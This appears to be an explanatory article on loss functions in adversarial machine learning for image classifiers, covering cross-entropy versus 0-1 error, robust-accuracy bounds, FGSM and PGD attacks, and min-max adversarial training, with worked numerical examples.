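# Loss functions in adversarial attacks and adversarial training

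## Predictions, errors and losses

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and ship. A loss function takes those scores and the correct class and returns a single number, which is larger when the prediction is worse. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until the average loss over a set of labelled images is low.

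An attacker can use the same procedure in reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates this method to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients to find inputs that fool a classifier. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such altered images during training and teach the model the correct label for each. Attackers and defenders both optimise a loss function, although both care about whether the model gets the answer wrong, which is related to the loss but not the same.

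### From scores to a loss

Suppose the classifier receives a picture of a cat and returns 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. These raw scores are the logits, and the prediction is the class with the largest logit, here cat. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the prediction, or the probabilities, the margin and the cross-entropy defined below, because they all depend only on the differences between logits.

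The softmax function converts logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^3 \approx 20.09$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 23.80. The model therefore gives cat a probability of 0.844, dog 0.114 and ship 0.042.

There are several ways to score this prediction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives formulas for two of them, the margin loss and cross-entropy.

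- The **margin** is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so $3 - 1 = 2$. It is positive when the prediction is correct. Its negative, here $-2$, is the margin loss, also known as the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner.
- The **0-1 error** is one if the prediction is wrong and zero if it is right. Here it is 0.
- The **cross-entropy** is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so $-\ln 0.844 = 0.170$.

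If the same logits had come from a picture of a dog, the margin would be $1 - 3 = -2$, the 0-1 error 1 and the cross-entropy 2.170. For a picture of a ship, these values would be $-3$, 1 and 3.170. The cross-entropy formula simplifies to $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The first term is 3.170 whatever the label, so the cross-entropies differ by exactly the gaps between the logits.

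The 0-1 error is identical for the dog and the ship because it records only whether the model was wrong. The other two measures are worse for the ship because they depend on how wrong the model was.

### Why the error needs a stand-in

The average 0-1 error over a test set is the error rate. Anyone deploying the classifier wants to keep this rate low, but gradient methods cannot lower it directly. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity the optimiser can adjust, and together the slopes give the direction in which to move.

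In the cat example, raising the cat logit from 3 to 3.1 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.170 to 0.155, so there is a slope to follow. The 0-1 error stays at 0. If the cat logit is lowered to 1.1 instead, the error is still 0, but at 0.9 the prediction has flipped to dog and the error is 1. The decision boundary lies between these two values, where the top two logits tie. The slope of the 0-1 error is undefined at the boundary and zero everywhere else.

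Grosse, in *Training a Classifier*, explains that classification error is not used as a training loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Frank (2025) makes the same observation in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* and adds that minimising the error directly is a combinatorial problem. Without a useful gradient, an optimiser has to search over which examples to classify correctly.

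Practitioners therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the 0-1 error. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) lists squared, hinge and logistic loss as the common convex choices (a function is convex if its graph never rises above a line segment joining two of its points).

These are easiest to compare with only two classes, because each is then a function of the margin $m$ alone. The softmax probability of the true class reduces to $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which gives:

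- cross-entropy: $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$
- hinge loss: $\max(0,\ 1 - m)$
- 0-1 error: 1 if $m \le 0$, otherwise 0 (counting a tie as an error)

Logistic loss is the same function as two-class cross-entropy. Some texts divide it by $\ln 2$, which changes its scale and nothing else.

| Margin | 0-1 error | Cross-entropy (logistic loss) | Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.127 | 3.069 | 3 |
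| −1 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.895 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.452 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0 |

Both surrogates, hinge loss and cross-entropy, fall as the margin grows, so lowering either one tends to push examples towards the correct side of the boundary. Hinge loss is zero from a margin of 1 upwards, whereas cross-entropy keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Squared loss, which in this setting is $(1-m)^2$, rises again above a margin of 1. At a margin of 4 it is 9, even though the example is well on the correct side of the boundary.

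The fourth column is included because a surrogate for minimisation should be an upper bound on the 0-1 error, so that a small surrogate guarantees a small error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) explains this requirement. Hinge loss meets it everywhere. Cross-entropy in natural logarithms narrowly fails it, since at a margin of zero the loss is 0.693 and the error is 1. Dividing by $\ln 2$ fixes the bound and, because it only rescales the loss, doesn't change which model minimises it.

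With three or more classes, cross-entropy depends on more than the margin. The cat picture has a margin of 2, but its cross-entropy is 0.170 rather than the 0.127 in the table, because the ship logit also contributes to the softmax total.

### What the attacker may change

A robustness claim needs a perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs that the attacker may use. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the answer "dog" would not be a flaw in the model. The set usually contains every image within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

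The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$. The usual budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets a stored value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change every value at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values.

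*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It also includes a version that limits the Euclidean length of the change, written $\ell_2$, to 0.5. Each limit is meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters the true label.

Real attackers need not respect such a limit. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that small-distance perturbation sets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them as a well-defined starting point, arguing that a model that fails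 here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

An adversarial example is a point in the perturbation set that the model misclassifies. If a change of at most 8/255 per value moves the cat image's logits from (3, 1, 0) to (1.8, 1.9, 0), the margin is $-0.1$, the model predicts "dog", and the attack has succeeded.

That would be a success for an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for one class chosen in advance. If the target were ship, the ship logit would have to exceed the other two, and the dog answer would be a failure. Sometimes only one direction of misclassification matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may worry about malicious programs that are classified as harmless and care little about the reverse.

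The robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies somewhere in their perturbation set. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and perturbation sets $\Delta(x_i)$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in \Delta(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[\text{the model's prediction at } x' \text{ differs from } y_i]$$

where the bracketed indicator is simply the 0-1 error at $x'$. One bad point anywhere in the set is enough to count the whole image as an error, and any wrong class will do. Since the unchanged image belongs to its own perturbation set, the robust error can never be lower than the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

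### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can compute that maximum by brute force. Even if the attacker changes values only in whole levels, each value of a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 settings, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for these sets, even for a single-layer network, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

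Researchers run an attack, which searches a small number of points, usually by following the gradient of some loss. If the attack finds an adversarial example, this proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, since anyone can run the model on the altered image and check. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one.

Measured robust accuracy is the share of images on which a given attack found no adversarial example. Every image that is truly robust is in that share, along with every image where the attack merely failed. So

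$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

for any attack, however good or bad. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason: a defender has to show that no attack works, and experiments can only cover the attacks that somebody tried.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that errors in the loss measured under an attack always make the model look safer than it is, whereas the loss on fresh test data in ordinary testing is not biased in either direction. They showed how large the error can be by testing the same published defences again with stronger attacks. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers, was 75% under the original style of evaluation and less than 10% under theirs. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet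 fell from 75% to zero.

If two attacks run on the same model, the same images and the same budget, both robust accuracy figures are upper bounds on the same true value, so the lower one is closer to it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) therefore grades each attack by how far its figure lies above the lowest one any attack reached. This comparison does not work across different models, where a lower figure could come from a stronger attack or a weaker model.

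Combining attacks can fool a model on more images than the best single attack does. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and attack B on images 3 and 4. Separately, they give measured robust accuracies of 70% and 80%. Together they fool the model on four images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 60%. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack by default but also invites outside attacks, and it tracks the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

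A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. For some models, researchers can certify that certain images have no adversarial example within the budget, and the share of certified images gives the bound. Croce and Hein report a case where this bound nearly meets the upper bound found by attacks. The model classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its developers had measured a robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack lowered that estimate to 93.96%, and at least 93.32% has been proven, so it remains unknown whether the model is robust on at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits. The two bounds are rarely this close. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues leave certified bounds out of their benchmark because these bounds often fall far below the true robustness, especially when certification played no part in the model's training.

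## What cross-entropy says about a model's errors

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the true class. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, 0.693 when it is 0.5, 2.303 when it is 0.1 and 4.605 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Information theorists call this quantity the surprise of an outcome because it is larger for less probable outcomes. With base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, the loss is measured in bits, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of exactly one bit.

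The 0-1 error depends on whether any other class had a probability at least as high as the true class's. Knowing the surprise is only sometimes enough to determine this.

### A score for probabilities

Some images do not determine their label. Suppose a set of photographs is so blurred that they all look the same to a classifier, and 70% of them show cats and 30% dogs. The classifier has to give every one of them the same probabilities. If $q_k$ is the true frequency of class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives it, the average cross-entropy over these photographs is

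$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on the model and here equals 0.611. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The average loss on these photographs therefore cannot fall below 0.611, and it reaches that minimum only when the model gives cat a probability of exactly 0.7. Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probabilities minimizes its average.

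| Probability given to cat | Prediction | Error rate | Divergence | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | cat | 30% | 0.778 | 1.389 |
| 0.70 | cat | 30% | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.51 | cat | 30% | 0.074 | 0.685 |
| 0.45 | dog | 70% | 0.127 | 0.738 |

If 70% of a set of photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, a classifier that gives cat a probability of 0.99 on every photograph makes the same decisions as one that gives it 0.70. Its cross-entropy loss is more than twice as high, though, because its loss on the dog photographs is very large. A classifier that gives cat 0.45 is wrong on most of the photographs, but its loss is still only about half that of the classifier that gives 0.99.

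A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the images it gives a 0.7 probability of showing a cat do show one. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes how any proper loss splits into calibration error and refinement error. The calibration error is how much the best possible post-processing of the model's outputs would lower the loss, and the refinement error is the loss that remains. In the table, replacing 0.99 with 0.70 would lower the loss by 0.778 without changing any decisions.

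The simplest such rule multiplies all the logits by one positive constant. The cat picture from the previous section has logits (3, 1, 0) and a loss of 0.170. Halving the logits raises the loss to 0.464 and doubling them lowers it to 0.021, but the prediction is "cat" in all three cases. Multiplying by the constant preserves the order of the logits at every input, including every input an attacker could choose, so it can change the worst-case cross-entropy a great deal without changing the robust error.

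Calibrating both models before comparing them helps, but their cross-entropies can still differ when their error rates are the same. Suppose the photographs are now a little sharper. One model still gives every photograph a cat probability of 0.70. Another sorts them into two equal groups, one with 88% cats and one with 52%, and gives each group its correct probability. Both models are perfectly calibrated, both always answer "cat", and both are wrong 30% of the time. Their average cross-entropies are 0.611 and 0.530. The second model's loss is lower because it separates the doubtful photographs from the clearer ones, which is useful to anyone who acts on the probabilities, for example by sending doubtful cases to a person.

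### Two thresholds for a single prediction

For one prediction among $K$ classes, there are two values of the loss that settle whether the model was right.

If the prediction is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as high as the true class's. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. A loss below $\ln 2$ therefore guarantees a correct prediction, however many classes there are.

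A cross-entropy loss above $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, guarantees a wrong prediction. If the prediction is correct, the true class has the largest of the $K$ probabilities. The largest is at least the average, $1/K$, so the loss is at most $\ln K$. A model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of exactly $\ln K$.

| Number of classes | Certainly correct below | Certainly wrong above | Undecided range for the true class's probability |
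|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | none |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 4.605 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| 1000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, derive the same limits from the logits. They also give logits that come arbitrarily close to each limit, so neither can be tightened.

Between the thresholds, the loss does not determine whether the prediction is correct. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.204. If the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly, each other class has about 0.08 and the prediction is correct. If 0.4 of it falls on a single class, the prediction is wrong. A correct prediction can even have a higher loss than a wrong one. If the true class has a probability of 0.11 and the other nine have 0.099 each, the prediction is correct and the loss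 is 2.207. If the true class has a probability just under one half and another class has just over one half, the prediction is wrong and the loss is only 0.70. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy may therefore prefer a correctly classified point to a misclassified one.

With two classes, $1/K$ equals 1/2, so there is no gap. Any loss below 0.693 means the prediction is correct, and any loss of 0.693 or more means it is wrong (again counting a tie as an error). With three classes, there is a range of losses that either a correct or a wrong prediction could have, and it widens with each class added. On ImageNet, which has 1000 classes, this range covers most of the losses that an uncertain prediction could have.

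### From single predictions to a ranking of models

Researchers usually want to know which of two models is more robust. Le and colleagues prove, in a version of their paper revised in October 2026, that comparing the models' average losses under attack cannot guarantee the right answer, whichever useful surrogate loss is used.

Their attacker is more general than the one described so far. It has one budget for the whole test set, rather than a separate limit for each image, and can use more of it on the images where it does the most damage. The attacker may replace the test data with any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of it, as long as the labels stay fixed. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and its order, from 1 to infinity, determines how the distances moved are combined. Order 1 limits the average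 distance, order 2 limits the root mean square, and order infinity limits the largest distance, which gives the usual perturbation set around each image. The theorems hold for every order.

By Theorem 1, the only losses whose worst-case average always ranks models in the same order as the robust error are positive multiples of the 0-1 error, plus an offset that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy does not have this form, and neither does any other loss with a useful slope.

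The core of the argument applies even without an attacker. Suppose a loss gives two different values to correct predictions of the same label, say 0.1 and 0.5. Model A is correct on every image, with a loss of 0.5 on each. Model B is correct on 99% of the images, with a loss of 0.1 on each, and wrong on the rest, with a loss of 3 on each. B's average loss is 0.129 and A's is 0.5, so the loss ranks B above A even though only B makes errors. If the loss on wrong predictions were higher than 3, B would still have the lower average as long as it made few enough of them. So a loss that always ranks models by accuracy must give every correct prediction of a label the same value. A similar construction shows that it must also give every wrong prediction of that label the same value.

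The gap between the two values must also be the same for all labels. Otherwise a model could replace a few errors that add a lot to the loss with slightly more errors that add little, which would lower its loss but raise its error. A loss that meets these conditions equals the 0-1 error multiplied by a constant, plus an amount that depends only on the label. That amount doesn't affect a comparison between two models because both are evaluated on the same labels.

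To extend the argument to include an attacker, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep each model's scores constant in a region around every point. At order infinity, no allowed move takes a point out of its region, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss and the argument still holds. At finite orders, the attacker can move a small share of the probability a long way, but spacing the points further apart makes that share as small as necessary. A variant of the proof covers inputs confined to a bounded region by shrinking the attacker's budget instead of increasing the spacing.

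### How wrong the ranking can be

For the usual losses, Theorem 2 shows that the two rankings can disagree even when the models' robust errors are far apart. Theorem 1 doesn't establish this, because it would still be true if the rankings differed only on near ties. Under Theorem 2, for any budget, there are a data set and two models such that one model has a robust error of zero, the other has a robust error arbitrarily close to 100%, and the fragile model has the lower worst-case loss.

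The theorem's one condition on the loss is that the lowest loss of a wrong prediction must be above the lowest loss of a correct prediction and no higher than the upper limit for correct predictions. For cross-entropy these three values are $\ln 2$, 0 and $\ln K$, so the condition is that the loss ranges of correct and wrong predictions overlap, from $\ln 2$ to $\ln K$.

A ten-class example at order infinity shows how the proof works. In this example, 99% of the data lies at one point and 1% lies at another, and the distance between them is three times the budget.

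- The **fragile model** is correct and very confident everywhere except at one spot, which lies exactly $\epsilon$ from the main point. There it narrowly prefers a wrong class, with a logit of 0.1 against 0 for the true class and −10 for the rest. Its loss at that spot is 0.745. The attacker moves the 99% there and cannot reach it with the remaining 1%, so the robust error is 99% and the worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.737.
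- The **low-confidence model** gives the same scores everywhere, with a logit of 0.1 for the true class and 0 for the other nine. It is never wrong, so its robust error is zero, but its cross-entropy is 2.213 at every point.

At finite orders, the proof needs only one data point. The attacker moves, say, 99% of that point's probability to a bad spot slightly further away, which uses up the budget exactly.

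With ten classes, the fragile model could be wrong on all of the data and still have the lower loss. With two classes the thresholds coincide, so it needs the 1% of data on which it is confidently correct. Suppose the logits differ by 0.001, favoring the wrong class at the fragile model's bad spot and the correct class everywhere for the low-confidence model. The losses at these points are 0.6936 and 0.6926. The confidently correct 1% brings the fragile model's average down to 0.687, below the 0.693 of the low-confidence model, which makes no errors. So with two classes, the cross-entropy on each example determines whether the prediction is correct, but the average can still rank the models in the wrong order.

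The margin loss has the same weakness. Its sign alone shows whether a prediction is right, for any number of classes, but large negative values on a few images can outweigh small positive values on many. Le and colleagues find that their condition holds for the margin loss, the DLR loss (the margin loss divided by a gap between logits), and the two-class logistic, exponential and hinge losses, so switching to one of these common surrogates does not restore the guarantee.

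These are existence proofs that use piecewise constant models, which training would not produce. They show that a lower worst-case loss does not imply a lower robust error. They do not establish how often the two measures rank trained networks differently, or whether fully minimising the worst-case loss would also minimise the robust error.

### Evidence from trained networks

Le and colleagues looked for the same reversal in real CIFAR-10 classifiers from the RobustBench collection. Their reference model, a ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues, is a fairly small image network that classifies 84.59% of the test images correctly without an attack. With a budget of 8/255, Le and colleagues' search lowered this to 58.54% at order infinity, 25.19% at order 2 and 12.89% at order 1, which shows how much an attacker gains by sharing a budget across images. They then compared the reference model with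 eight others by estimating each model's worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy.

On the full test set, one of the eight models was more accurate under attack than the reference model at all three orders, but it also had higher cross-entropy. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore have meant choosing the less robust one.

Another comparison reproduces the extreme case of Theorem 2. For each pair of models, Le and colleagues used a single unmodified test image as the entire data set. They chose the image so that the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy had an error of 1 and the other model had an error of 0. This confirms that trained networks can behave like the models in the proof, but it doesn't show how common such images are, because they were selected to produce this result.

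The full-test comparison is better evidence, but its reported losses could be too low, and by different amounts for different models. The candidate points came from a search that looks for the nearest misclassified input and then closes in on the decision boundary. These points are well suited to measuring the error, but the highest cross-entropy may well lie elsewhere in the perturbation set.

Another experiment, from 2026, seems at first to show a much larger mismatch. The researchers trained three small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One was trained normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. They attacked all three with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises the loss and returns it to the perturbation set whenever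 it leaves.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Measured robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Measured robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

At the end of the attack, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average cross-entropies, 0.388 and 0.440. The researchers contrasted this with the 60-percentage-point gap in the last column and concluded that average loss does not reliably separate robust models from weaker ones.

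However, they recorded those losses at a budget of 0.1, and the 60-point gap is at a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the two robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so similar losses went with similar accuracies. The result therefore shows that the loss under a small attack is a poor guide to errors under a larger one. This is a weaker finding than a disagreement between loss and error under the same attack. Even at 0.1 the losses and accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the losses come from one random starting point on 3,000 images that each network had classified correctly, while the accuracies come from three starting points on all 10,000 test images. The experiment also covers only one data set and one small architecture.

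From the same recordings, the researchers noted the step at which the network first misclassified each image. At a budget of 0.1, this measure separated the two adversarially trained networks more clearly than the average loss did, and the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The measure checks for misclassification directly, so differences in confidence do not affect it.

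### What an average loss can still establish

Average cross-entropy is the right measure for someone who needs probabilities and not just decisions, because no other probabilities have a lower expected cross-entropy than the true ones. It is also useful during training because it changes smoothly as the model improves, even when no prediction flips. On a small test set, it can show progress too slight to change the error rate.

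Since cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, a low average also limits the number of errors:

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}$$

for any number of classes. An average of 0.1 means that the model is wrong on at most 14.4% of the images. At 0.5 the limit is already 72%, and from 0.693 upwards it says nothing. The fragile model in the ten-class example has a loss of 0.737, just inside the range where the bound is empty.

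A high average cross-entropy does not imply that a model made any errors unless it exceeds $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Above that value, at least one prediction must be wrong. An average of 0.5 could come from a model that gives the correct class a probability of about 0.61 on every image, and so makes no errors. It could also come from a model that is correct and almost certain on 90% of the images but badly wrong on the rest, with a loss of 5 on each.

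The upper limit also applies to robust error if the loss for each example is the true maximum over its perturbation set. Robust error is then at most the average of these maximum cross-entropies divided by $\ln 2$. An attack may not find the maximum, so using the bound requires a proof that the loss stays low everywhere in the set.

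## Why attackers and defenders optimise the same loss

To find the highest loss around an image, an attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each pixel value. Training software already uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers of the network and computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. Continuing the calculation back to the image gives the slope with respect to every pixel value. An early and very fast attack followed this gradient of the training loss, and the standard form of adversarial training developed from this attack.

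### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the training loss with its straight-line approximation around the image. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss $L$ in the $i$-th pixel value and $\delta_i$ is the change to that value, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

With a limit of $\epsilon$ on each value, the attacker can choose every $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The sum is largest if $\delta_i$ is $+\epsilon$ wherever the slope is positive and $-\epsilon$ wherever it is negative:

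$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs a single gradient, and it moves an input value with a tiny slope as far as one with a large slope.

A classifier with three inputs and two classes, labelled +1 and −1, is small enough to attack by hand. It computes the score $w \cdot x$ with weights $w = (2, -1, 1)$ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. The score is the difference between the two logits, so it equals the margin for an input with label +1. The input $x = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ has label +1, a margin of $1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3$ and a cross-entropy of $\ln(1 + e^{-1.3}) = 0.241$.

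The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is $-0.214\,w$, or $(-0.428,\ 0.214,\ -0.214)$. FGSM therefore lowers the first and third values by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$. The margin falls by $2\epsilon + \epsilon + \epsilon = 4\epsilon$.

| Budget | Altered input | Margin | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | 1.3 | 0.241 | correct |
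| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.05, −0.15) | 0.3 | 0.554 | correct |
| 0.4 | (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) | −0.3 | 0.854 | wrong |

The prediction flips once the budget passes $1.3/4 = 0.325$. The straight-line approximation underestimates the loss, giving 0.455 instead of 0.554 at a budget of 0.25, because the loss curves upwards. It still picks the change that raises the loss most. The score is linear, so no other change within the budget lowers the margin further, and with two classes the loss is highest where the margin is lowest. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the model in this example. FGSM fails to flip the prediction at 0.25, which therefore proves that this input has no adversarial example within that budget, whereas a failed attack on a deep network could not prove this.

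*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) states that, for any convex loss on a linear model, the worst change shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. If the budget limits the change to each value separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, here 4. If it limits the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights, here $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

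The effect grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, all of size $m$. A budget of 8/255 lets FGSM move its score by about $96m$. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by only about $1.7m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around an image. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised a logistic regression's error from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling MNIST 3s from 7s. With the same budget, it fooled a deep network on 89.4% of the MNIST test images.

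### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not exactly linear, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way by the time the attack reaches the edge of the perturbation set. PGD takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one. A typical run has these steps:

1. **Start.** Pick a random point in the perturbation set.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the slope of the loss in every pixel value at the current point.
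3. **Step.** Move each value by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. **Projection.** If the new point lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. **Repeat** the gradient, step and projection a fixed number of times.
6. **Restart** from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run found a misclassified point.

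In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

The attack is called projected gradient descent, although it performs gradient ascent because it increases the loss. When each pixel value has a separate limit, projection means clipping each value to its allowed range. Suppose a stored pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start puts the value at 105 and the slope of the loss with respect to that value stays positive, the value moves to 107 and then to 109. Projection brings it back to 108, where it stays. The attack also clips values to the range that an image file allows.

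The number and size of the steps determine how much of the set a run can explore. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained its CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, enough to go from the centre of the set to its edge but not from one edge to the other. The Fashion-MNIST experiment from the previous section, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which was enough to cross the set from edge to edge.

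These settings matter enough that Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, treat PGD as a family of attacks. The tester chooses the number of steps and restarts, a step-size schedule, a rule that turns gradients into steps, and a loss to maximise. They found that the common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step of around a tenth of the perturbation budget was never the best choice on the models they tested. Their version also checks every point it visits for misclassification, so it can keep an adversarial example even if a later, correctly classified point has a higher loss.

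### Training as a game

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack for training, giving equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on the FGSM version of each image. They recomputed the FGSM images as the network changed. In their MNIST experiments, this cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of such training as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

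Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ for the allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for parameters that keep even that loss low. In each round of training, the developers use an attack to alter a batch of images, then update the parameters as if the altered images were ordinary training images.

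FGSM and PGD are two ways of approximating the inner maximum, and Mądry and colleagues showed how much the difference matters. They trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Accuracy without attack | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
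| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than unaltered images, but PGD fooled it every time. It had overfitted to the narrow range of changes that a one-step attack produces. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, accordingly describes the training procedure as an approximation to the min-max problem, and one whose quality depends on the strength of the attack.

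### What Danskin's theorem allows

The worst change $\delta$ to an image depends on the model's parameters, so after an update the attacker would choose a different $\delta$. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a limitation of FGSM training. FGSM uses the sign function, which is flat except where it jumps, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change. They tried attacks with a usable gradient instead, but training on them had a weaker effect.

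Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows when the response can be ignored. It assumes that the loss has a gradient in the parameters, that this gradient varies continuously with both the parameters and $\delta$, and that the perturbation set is closed and bounded. If exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

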